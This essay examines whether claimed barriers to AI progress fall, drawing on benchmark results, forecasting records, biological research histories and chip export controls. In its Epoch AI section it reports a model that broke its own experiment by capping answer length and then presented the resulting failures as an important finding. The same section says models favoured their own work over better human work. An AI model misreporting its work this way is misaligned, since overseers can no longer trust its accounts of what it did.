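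The supply of human text is still limited. Developers worked around the limit with reinforcement learning, which probably affected what AI became good at. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. AI has improved most in those areas, while open-ended work has lagged. If the shortage of text encouraged this shift, it helped determine what kind of AI arrived as well as when.

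### An exam and a set of freelance jobs

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Experts in many subjects wrote its questions, and the organisers kept only those that leading models had failed, which guaranteed low scores at the start. The best model in the original paper, by Long Phan and colleagues, got 8%. They expected scores to rise, and thought models might well pass 50% by the end of 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). It could use tools, which the models in the original paper could not, so not all of the improvement comes from the model itself.

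Phan and colleagues warned that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself show that AI could do research. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work because it tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

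When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent did work at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, helped by better software for running the agents. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for the next-best models in its comparison. The barrier is falling, but a client who gave Fable 5.2 all of the projects would still get worse work than a professional's on nearly six out of ten.

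### How forecasters did

Barriers like these have fallen sooner than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Assuming that what they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

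In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and it scored 53% by the end of 2025.

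Forecasts about unsolved mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given only a 7% chance of that by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt had predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

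Many of these errors came from a single surprise. Todd explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024 and that forecasters, including him, did not know whether the faster pace would last. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, slightly overestimated the speed of events. Todd cites its authors' estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

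### Promises that took longer

#### Driverless cars

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within about five years. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in suburban Phoenix eight years later, in October 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car.

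By February 2026 Waymo was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025. Both are substantial businesses, but they serve a small fraction of the world's roads. Whether the barrier has fallen depends on the original claim, because cars can drive themselves around chosen cities but no company sells one that can go anywhere a human driver can. Alexander's estimate that Waymo lost five years to regulation suggests that regulation explains part of the wait.

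#### Household robots

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions also includes a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010. Moravec was also known for observing that it is easier to make computers play chess than to make them see and move as well as a toddler.

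Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for years, but they do only one chore. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid household robot. It planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through tasks it had not yet learned. LeCun's complaint that robots struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do was still current in 2026, more than sixty years after Simon's forecast.

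#### Confident false answers

LLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they give false answers without any sign of doubt. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted in June 2023 that developers would largely eliminate the problem by 2025.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one. In the autumn of 2026 the rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%. Each rate is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. If two models each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, one with a 59% rate would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly, while one with a 4% rate would answer one or two wrongly and admit ignorance on the rest.

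The size of the range suggests that models still hallucinate partly because of how developers train and reward them. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so models learn to guess, as students do in a multiple-choice exam. A model that rarely guesses already exists, but it may also decline some questions it could have answered correctly. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick argues that hallucinations and simple errors are no longer the main weakness of the best models. He finds these models close to expert level on most computer work but well behind people in parts of many tasks, and says the gaps have become harder to describe.

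### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tried to find such gaps by giving models its own staff's work. In an early attempt, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tested whether AI could do his job. The AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. A later, larger study tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another.

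In October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The missing 35% may be the hardest part. In one experiment Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of the runs could not return one. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

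*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a new round in November that included both models. None of the six models in the round met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

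However, the finding covers only the tasks that were left. Hong and colleagues say they had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If an organisation drops each task once AI can do it, AI will always fail the remaining tasks, however much of the work it has taken over.

### How much can fallen barriers tell us?

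Many claimed barriers have fallen, which justifies distrust of anyone who says, as Bar-Hillel did, that no imaginable program could do something. The record also shows that a real limit on one kind of machine may not apply to its successor. But it is weaker evidence about how soon the next barrier will fall.

#### Who chose the cases

People remember Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen because it makes a good story about a critic who was wrong. Critics who correctly predicted that a project would fail are mostly forgotten, along with the project. A list of famous failures can therefore support almost any conclusion, depending on who compiles it. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions collects failed forecasts, largely by optimists such as Simon and Moravec, so it cannot show how often optimists are right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the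 "loudest" predictions. It had settled five by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

Taken alone, the ledger suggests that people overestimate AI, while Todd's results suggest that they underestimate it. Todd's evidence is better for judging recent progress, because he and many others answered the same questions before anyone knew the results. But many of those questions were about test scores, so his results may not apply to household robots.

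#### Tests and the abilities behind them

A score can rise much faster than the ability it is meant to measure. o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, but a version of it later scored 3% on a harder test of the same ability. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why AI does better on tests than at work. Test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and they tend to set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of what people can do. Developers also sometimes train models for particular tests.

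Designers also keep replacing the tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test in November that covers work such as chip design, finance and biology, and the best model scored 12%. If models reach 90% on it by next year, enthusiasts will count it as another fallen barrier and sceptics will point to its successor. Much work has no test at all. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that supplies AI laboratories with expert work, compares 29 tests with official descriptions of American jobs. It finds that only 208 of 923 occupations include a task that the tests cover with at least five questions. The record of fallen barriers is therefore weak evidence about the other 715.

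Research is probably the most important kind of work for the delay argument, because AI that could do it might remove the remaining obstacles itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tested whether AI can do AI research and found early evidence that it cannot yet. But Todd drew a similar distinction in mathematics, between known problems and new ideas, and it held for about a year.

#### Long waits are still under way

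The older barriers took between 17 and 59 years to fall, while several recent ones took less than two. Research effort has grown enormously, which could explain the difference, but so could the short time since the recent barriers were named. A barrier named in 2024 can be counted as fallen only if it fell within about two years, and any recent barrier that takes longer is not in the comparison yet.

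Averaging only the barriers that have already fallen can be misleading. If critics named ten barriers in 2024, and three fell after one year and seven after forty, the average wait for those that had fallen by 2026 would be one year. The average for all ten would be (3 × 1 + 7 × 40) ÷ 10 = 28.3 years. Estimates of how long barriers last have to include those still standing, such as the barriers to building driverless cars that can go anywhere and robots that can do the housework.

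The best way to predict how long a new barrier will last is probably to look at what happened to similar ones. When AI scores close to zero on a new test with clear answers, recent experience suggests that it could do well within a year or two. That experience is much less useful for predicting when AI will complete a whole research project without supervision or clean a stranger's kitchen. The table lists the cases, including promises that barriers would soon fall.

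| Claim | Author and date | Permanent or temporary? | What happened | Time since the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers cannot translate well, because they lack knowledge of the world | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Permanent | Language models passed 90% on similar puzzles in 2019 | 59 years |
| Adding layers to perceptrons will probably not help | Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Left open | Backpropagation trained such networks in 1986; AlexNet won in 2012 | 17 and 43 years |
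| Combinatorial explosion defeats general methods | Lighthill, 1973 | Doubted a general solution; gave no proof | Computers beat leading players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 | 24 and 43 years |
| Bigger LLMs will not solve new puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Chollet, 2019 | Temporary | o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024; latest best 98.5% | 5 years |
| AI lacks the reasoning for harder puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | ARC Prize, March 2025 | Temporary | Fable 5 scored 89.2% by June 2026; latest best 95.8% | About 15 months |
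| AI cannot learn new games as people do (ARC-AGI-3) | ARC Prize, spring 2026 | Temporary | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026; latest best 100% | About 6 months |
| Developers will run out of good text before 2026 | Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Temporary | Supply still limited; laboratories found other ways to train | No stall after 4 years |
| AI fails expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | Phan and colleagues, January 2025 | Temporary | Best score rose from 8% to 74.2% | 22 months |
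| AI cannot do most freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, October 2025 | Temporary | Best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% | 13 months, still standing |
| Ordinary people will soon use driverless cars | Brin, 2012 | Temporary: about 5 years | Public service from 2020, still in chosen cities | 8 years for a first service; 14 so far for driving anywhere |
| Machines will do any human work, including housework | Simon, 1965 | Temporary: 20 years | Robots still struggle with ordinary chores | 61 years, still standing |
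| Developers will largely eliminate confident false answers | Suleyman, 2023 | Temporary: by 2025 | Rates from 4% to 59% in autumn 2026 | 3 years, still standing in many models |
| AI does not meet staff standards at Epoch AI | Hong, November 2026 | Temporary | No model met the standard on any remaining task | Under a month, still standing |

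## What do cases from biology show?

Most of the recent barriers in AI are too new to show how long a stubborn one lasts, but biology has older cases. Biologists have cloned a mammal, which experts had called impossible. They have also predicted the shapes of proteins and treated patients by changing their genes. They still have no HIV vaccine and no simulation of a whole human brain, though people in charge of both efforts once expected quick results.

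### Cloning a mammal

To clone an animal by nuclear transfer, a biologist replaces the genetic material in an egg with the nucleus of a cell from the animal she wants to copy. In 1962, John Gurdon used this method to raise adult frogs from the gut cells of tadpoles, but Kind and Schnieke note in *Cloning Mammals* that stray reproductive cells in his samples left the result in doubt. Nuclei from adult frogs produced tadpoles that seldom developed much further. Most biologists concluded that a cell loses the ability to produce a whole animal as it specialises, perhaps because its DNA changes permanently.

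McGrath and Solter tested nuclear transfer in mice (*Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development*, 1984). They removed the nuclei from fertilised eggs that had not yet divided and replaced them with nuclei from embryos of different ages. When the new nucleus came from another one-cell embryo, more than 90% of the eggs grew into blastocysts, which are balls of about a hundred cells. Some eggs given nuclei from two-cell embryos also became blastocysts, but none given nuclei from four-cell or later embryos did. They concluded that "the cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer is biologically impossible".

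In fact, a few months before the paper appeared, ewes had given birth to three lambs that Steen Willadsen had cloned by merging cells from eight-cell embryos with emptied, unfertilised eggs. McGrath and Solter had used fertilised eggs because unfertilised mouse eggs were too fragile. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, suggest why this made a difference. An egg contains substances that can reset an incoming nucleus, but after fertilisation the egg's own nuclei may absorb them, so removing those nuclei would remove the substances too. Harvard University's *100 years biochemical sciences tutorial* describes a later test of this explanation. In 2007 researchers cloned mice with fertilised eggs by removing the chromosomes during cell division, when the nucleus has broken down and released its contents.

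The 1984 experiment was therefore sound, but its conclusion covered all mammals, even though the result showed only a limit on one way of preparing a mouse egg.

Willadsen had copied embryos, but copying an adult took a second change, which Keith Campbell and Ian Wilmut worked out at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh. A dividing cell copies its DNA before it splits. After nuclear transfer, the egg copies whatever DNA it has received, so if the donor cell had already copied its DNA, the embryo ends up with too many chromosomes or damaged ones. Campbell and Wilmut starved the donor cells for five days so that they stopped dividing before they copied their DNA. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Dolly the sheep*, the team got no lambs from cells at random stages of the cell cycle and four from cells they had synchronised.

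In 1996, researchers at the Roslin Institute fused 277 udder cells from a six-year-old ewe with eggs whose nuclei had been removed, and obtained 29 embryos fit to implant. They placed the embryos in 13 ewes and got one lamb, Dolly, 12 years after the claim that cloning mammals was impossible.

The work was slow and poorly funded. Sheep breed once a year, so when the team disagreed about why an earlier experiment had succeeded, it had to wait for the next breeding season to find out. Kind and Schnieke, who worked for a nearby biotechnology company, recall that there was no money to include adult cells until their employer took the risk of paying for them. Wilmut guessed that only ten or a dozen laboratories in the world were trying to clone mammals. Several prominent scientists dismissed Dolly as a fraud or a fluke. The doubts lasted 17 months, until an independent DNA test confirmed her origin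 and a team in Hawaii reported that it had cloned an adult mouse.

Cloning still fails most of the time. Campbell, Alberio and colleagues, in *Cloning*, put the 2005 success rate at 0 to 5% of constructed embryos. Scientists have cloned more than twenty species, but laws and their own reluctance have kept them from cloning humans.

Doctors hoped to grow replacement tissue from cloned human embryos, but few women would donate eggs. Kind and Schnieke report that researchers at Harvard spent two years and $100,000 on advertising and found only one donor. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto added four genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them into cells very similar to embryonic ones, without using eggs. Nobody solved the egg shortage, but Yamanaka's method made it matter much less, and research moved to that technology.

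### Predicting the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen showed that an enzyme he had unfolded would fold itself up again in a test tube. The sequence of amino acids therefore had to contain the information that fixes the shape, so in principle somebody could predict the shape from the sequence.

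Cyrus Levinthal had pointed out in 1969 why nobody could do it by trying every shape. If each of 100 amino acids can take just three positions, the chain has

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷

possible shapes. At ten trillion a second, checking them all would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet real proteins often fold in less than a second. This is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill blamed for AI's failures, with the difference that nature visibly gets round it.

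In 1994 researchers began CASP, a contest held every two years. Contestants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes a laboratory has measured but not yet published, and try to predict those shapes. On the main score, about 90 out of 100 counts as roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. The best entries in 2016 scored only around 40 on the hardest proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. A redesigned version scored 87 on the hardest proteins in 2020 and had a median score of 92 across all proteins.

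Better neural networks explain part of the jump, and more data explains the rest. An equally good program in 1985 would have had little to learn from. The public archive of measured protein structures opened in 1971 with seven entries and held about 170,000 by 2020, each the result of laboratory work. Biologists had also sequenced the same proteins in thousands of species. When two positions in a protein tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape, and AlphaFold could learn from such patterns.

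AlphaFold predicts a protein chain's final shape without simulating how the chain folds, a process biologists still study. It is less useful for proteins that have no single fixed shape. As with Go, researchers found a way to get the answer without doing the search.

### Gene therapy

In September 1990 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) treated a four-year-old girl, Ashanti DeSilva, whose immune system did not work because she lacked an enzyme called ADA. They took some of her white blood cells, used a modified virus to insert a working copy of the gene, and returned the cells to her blood. She did well, but she was also taking the enzyme as a drug, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped.

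More than a hundred trials followed within a few years. By 1995 the NIH was spending about $200 million a year on gene therapy. That year, a panel it had asked to review the field found that none of the trials had clearly shown a benefit to patients. The panel blamed poor methods of delivering genes and said researchers should return to basic science.

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a large dose of a virus carrying a gene. The virus had set off a massive immune reaction. Regulators stopped the university's trials, and investors left gene therapy. The next year a team in Paris reported that it had given working immune systems to infants with another inherited disease. But in some children the virus used in the treatment had inserted its gene next to one that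 promotes cancer. Five of the 20 children in this trial and a similar one in London developed leukaemia, and one died.

Researchers responded by delivering genes with adeno-associated viruses, which provoke a weaker immune reaction and seldom insert themselves into chromosomes, and with lentiviruses altered to be less likely to switch on neighbouring genes. European regulators approved their first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012. In 2016, 26 years after Ashanti DeSilva's treatment, they approved one for ADA deficiency, the disease she had. American regulators approved a therapy for an inherited form of blindness in 2017, and in 2023 British regulators approved the first treatment that edits a patient's genes with CRISPR.

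Anyone who said in 1999 that the death would only delay gene therapy was right. But an investor who acted on that view would probably have lost money, and most patients waiting at the time had to wait well over a decade longer. Even approved treatments did not always reach patients. Glybera cost about €1 million, and its makers sold only one course before letting its licence lapse in 2017.

### The HIV vaccine

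On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. According to the text that McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues, she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), an official paper from the same day, predicted more firmly that a vaccine would be ready for testing within two years and that there would eventually be an effective one. The science journalist Judith Randal doubted the forecast at the time in a column for MIT Technology Review.

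The forecast about testing was off by only about a year, since the NIH began its first trial in people in 1987. The mistake was assuming that a vaccine in testing would soon be in use. In an interview that National History Day reproduces, Heckler recalled asking Robert Gallo, who led the research, when a vaccine would be available. She said he answered two years, which "turned out to be totally incorrect".

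#### Why the usual method fails

A vaccine normally exposes the immune system to a harmless version of a virus, or a piece of one, so that it can make antibodies that recognise the real virus. A single surface protein had been enough for hepatitis B. Researchers tried the same approach with HIV's envelope protein, which the virus uses to enter cells (张, 2026, *攻坚40余年，HIV疫苗研发终见曙光*, in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily).

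But HIV makes many errors when it copies itself. *Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research* gives a rate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ errors per letter of its genome each time the virus reproduces. The genome has about 9,700 letters, so roughly one copy in three has a mutation, and an infected person can carry millions of variants of the envelope protein within a day. Antibodies against one variant often don't work against others. According to aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026), the parts of the envelope that the immune system responds to most readily also vary the most, so they act as decoys. The parts that the virus cannot easily change are covered by sugar molecules or exposed only briefly.

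HIV also inserts its genes into the chromosomes of long-lived immune cells, where it can stay dormant and produce nothing for the immune system to detect. Many vaccines work even if they allow a brief infection, because the body then clears it. *Beyond PrEP* points out that HIV establishes its hidden reservoir within days, so a vaccine has to stop almost all of the virus's early growth.

Each attempt to find out what works takes years. RV144, an HIV vaccine trial in Thailand, enrolled more than 16,000 people, and in 2009, after six years, it showed 31% protection. aidsmap calls this the only significant result from any trial of whether an HIV vaccine protects people. Researchers then tested almost the same vaccine in South Africa and stopped in 2020 because it was not working. It had produced a stronger immune response than the Thai vaccine, but a less specific one, possibly because the researchers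 had changed the ingredient that boosts the response.

#### Where the search stands

A few people with HIV eventually make broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains of the virus. The antibodies come too late to clear these people's infections, but they show researchers what to aim for. The current strategy is to find the rare immune cells that could come to make such antibodies and guide their development with a series of different injections.

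In 2026 this worked in monkeys. Pandey reports in *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study* that about 44% of the macaques given one vaccine produced broadly neutralising antibodies. In small human trials, nearly everyone produced the precursors of such antibodies, and booster injections improved them in some people. 张 reports that no vaccine has yet produced the mature antibodies in a person, and some experimental schedules need more than ten different ingredients. In *A Population-Based HIV Vaccine Efficacy Trial Design*, Gray (2026) expects the next trial of whether a vaccine protects people to be at least five years away. That would be at least 47 years after Heckler's announcement.

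A drug now does part of what an HIV vaccine is meant to do. Two injections of lenacapavir a year give strong protection against HIV, and more than 50,000 people in nine African countries had used it by the end of June 2026. The drug also makes a vaccine harder to test, because fewer people in a trial catch HIV if they are taking it. To use invented figures, if 3% of unprotected people catch HIV each year, there would be 150 infections a year among 5,000 people given a dummy vaccine, to compare with the vaccinated group. If all of them also took a drug that prevents 95% of infections, there would be seven or eight.

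### Simulating a brain

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference in Oxford that his team could build a model of the human brain within ten years. He already ran the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulated small pieces of rat brain on a supercomputer. In 2013 the European Union chose his larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, for funding that might reach €1 billion over a decade. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 objecting to its aims and management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. The project spent about €600 million and ended in 2023. It produced brain atlases and shared computing tools, but no simulated human brain. The largest detailed model Markram's team had published by 2015 covered about 31,000 rat neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

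Smaller animals give a better idea of what is missing.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Volunteers in a project called OpenWorm have been trying to simulate the animal since 2011. In 2024, researchers in Beijing connected a model of 136 of the neurons to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food. But they had to adjust the connection strengths until the model matched recordings from real worms. None of these models does everything a worm does.

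In 2024, researchers published a map of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. The simulation treats the neurons as nearly identical and leaves out learning and hormones.

The most detailed map of the mouse brain, published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex and contains about half a billion connections. The whole brain is several hundred cubic millimetres. Late that year, a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate some nine million neurons, about as many as in a mouse's entire cortex. Nobody has a full wiring diagram of the cortex, so the team filled in many of the connections from averages.

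This work is therefore limited mainly by a lack of measurements, not of computing power. A map made from dead tissue doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes as the animal learns, and nobody can yet measure those things across a whole living brain. Markram made his forecast as if the main problem were building a simulated brain.

### Which features went with a short delay?

The barriers that fell did so after 12, 26 and 48 years. These waits resemble those for AI's older barriers, such as translation and Go, rather than those for the tests that AI has recently passed within months. The table compares five features that might have made a difference.

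| Case | Working example in nature | Feedback | Routes | Money | Does the target adapt? | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a mammal | Partial: frogs | Clear, but once a year | Several species and kinds of egg | Little and uncertain | No | 12 years from the 1984 claim |
| Protein shapes | Yes | Fast and clear | Several | Modest, but steady for the archive | No | 48 years from Anfinsen's prize |
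| Gene therapy | Yes: viruses insert genes | Slow, sometimes unclear | Several viruses | Interrupted after 1999 | No | 26 years from the first trial to an approved treatment for the same disease |
| HIV vaccine | Partial: rare antibodies | Very slow | Many, with shared obstacles | Large for decades | Yes | 42 years so far |
| Human brain simulation | The brain, but no copy of one | No agreed test | Few | Large, then ended | No | 17 years so far |

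A working example in nature proves that something is possible, but it gives little indication of when people will manage it. Every living cell folds proteins, yet for 48 years biologists could not predict the resulting shapes. An example can also fail to persuade people. Despite Gurdon's experiments with frogs, the prevailing view for years was that mammalian cells had lost the flexibility of amphibian ones, according to *The novel tool of cell reprogramming for applications in molecular medicine*.

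The speed of feedback doesn't predict well which problems were solved sooner either, since cloning was solved first even though a sheep experiment took a year. The clarity of feedback is a better predictor. Researchers could easily tell whether a ewe had given birth to a clone and whether a predicted protein matched the measured shape. It was harder to judge the effect of gene therapy on its first patient, who was also taking another drug, and neuroscientists disagree about what a simulated brain would have to do to count as a success. Still, CASP provided clear scores for more than two decades before the data and the networks were good enough to solve protein structure prediction. Once they were, quick feedback helped researchers improve their methods within a few years.

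Having several approaches helped cloning researchers, who succeeded with sheep after failing with mice. HIV researchers have also tried many approaches, including vaccines that train immune cells to kill infected ones, but nearly all of them have to work against the same changing virus. The approach that worked was a drug, which protects people without a vaccine.

Funding is the worst predictor of success. Dolly came from a small team that had to persuade a company to pay for the crucial experiment, while HIV vaccines and brain simulation each received hundreds of millions. These two are the most expensive projects here and the only ones that haven't succeeded, perhaps because governments spend most on problems that are important and hard. Gaps in funding can still hurt, and Brunet (2026), in *Global Health Watch*, describes the NIH's November 2026 funding calls for HIV trial networks as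 long-awaited.

The adapting target does single out HIV. It fails with the brain, which does nothing to evade the people who want to simulate it.

#### How little five cases can prove

With so few cases, a useless feature can easily look useful. Suppose each feature were no better than a coin toss at predicting whether a barrier fell. The chance that a given feature would be right in at least four of the five cases is 6/32, or about 19%. With five features to try, the chance that at least one does that well is

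1 − (26/32)⁵ ≈ 65%.

So the apparent success of clear feedback could be luck, especially as it is a refinement that comes from looking at the results.

The cases can't yield a rate either. Researchers overcame three of these five barriers, but all five are famous examples that somebody chose knowing the outcomes. Adding two unsolved problems, a cure for Alzheimer's disease and a universal flu vaccine, would lower the success rate from 60% to 43%, and adding two solved ones, in vitro fertilisation and the sequencing of the human genome, would raise it again.

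The age of a barrier also doesn't reliably predict whether it will last. In 2014, 42 years after Anfinsen's Nobel Prize, scores for predicting the structures of the hardest proteins had improved little for a decade. Under Lindy's Law, the chance of a solution within six years was 6/(42 + 6) = 12.5%, and one came in 2020. The search for an HIV vaccine has now also lasted 42 years. The protein case is a reason not to call that search hopeless, but it doesn't show that a vaccine is six years away.

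### Which of these features does AI share?

The human brain is a working example for AI, but as with proteins, we can't use the example to predict when the work will succeed. The brain simulations are more relevant to Chalmers's argument, which relies mainly on emulation. Progress since 2009 fits his timetable of centuries far better than Markram's ten years.

Feedback depends on the task. Developers can check a proof or a program automatically, many thousands of times a day. Tests such as Chollet's puzzles resemble CASP in having a clear score, which researchers could raise quickly once they had a suitable method. Open-ended research is closer to brain simulation, where people first have to agree on what counts as success.

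AlphaFold is also an example of AI removing an obstacle in another field, so people who expect AI to remove the obstacles to its own progress could cite it. But AlphaFold had 170,000 measured structures to learn from, which experimenters had spent half a century producing. An AI trying to solve an open problem in AI research would have less help if nobody had compiled a comparable record of right answers.

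The HIV case is a reason not to rely on there being several routes to AI, because the routes may all share an obstacle. Generous funding was neither necessary nor sufficient in the biological cases, so AI's plentiful funding today doesn't guarantee that its obstacles will be overcome.

Neither Chalmers nor Alexander argues that the problem of building AGI adapts to defeat solutions, as a virus does. Even in the stagnation world that Fisher and Severini describe, the bottlenecks don't adapt in this way. Political obstacles can, because a government that sees companies getting around a law can rewrite it.

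## Do bans, pauses and export controls only delay AI?

The US government has already changed its chip rules to cover a workaround. In October 2022 it began restricting the advanced chips that Chinese companies could buy. Some of those companies then rented the same kinds of chips in data centres abroad, and in November 2026 the government extended its restrictions to renting. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, would expect all such measures to fail eventually.

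### Mechanize's evidence

Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one soon follows, often from several people at once. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who considered multiple discovery the normal pattern in science and thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first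 became available in about 2020, and that OpenAI trained the model two years later.

They also point to civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

Finally, they cite controls that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

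In *Technocalvinism* (October 2025), Luke Drago objects that if Mechanize's founders really thought their cause was inevitable, they would not need to recruit engineers through their essay. Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, is also trying to influence where engineers work, since he wants them to build AI that assists workers instead. His objection isn't quite fair, because an inevitable event can still happen sooner with help. But if a few more engineers can speed up automation, a law can presumably delay it.

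### What simultaneous invention shows

Without Bell, the world would have had Gray's telephone. This is a good reason for a single engineer to doubt that refusing to work on AI will stop it. A ban is different because it applies to every inventor at once. Suppose five teams each have a 50% chance of inventing something within ten years, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is

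1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

If one team gives up, the chance that at least one team succeeds falls only to 94%, but if a law cuts every team's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult from making aluminium, so their story is weak evidence of which case applies to a technology that governments oppose.

If inventions arrive together because they need the same earlier inventions, anyone who controls the earlier ones can affect when the later ones arrive. Mechanize itself says that GPT-4 couldn't be built until the necessary chips existed. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they all rely on machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. Governments can therefore restrict chips more easily than they could restrict encryption software, which anyone could copy for free. But a trained AI model is also a file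 that people can copy, so chip controls work much better before someone has trained a dangerous model than afterwards.

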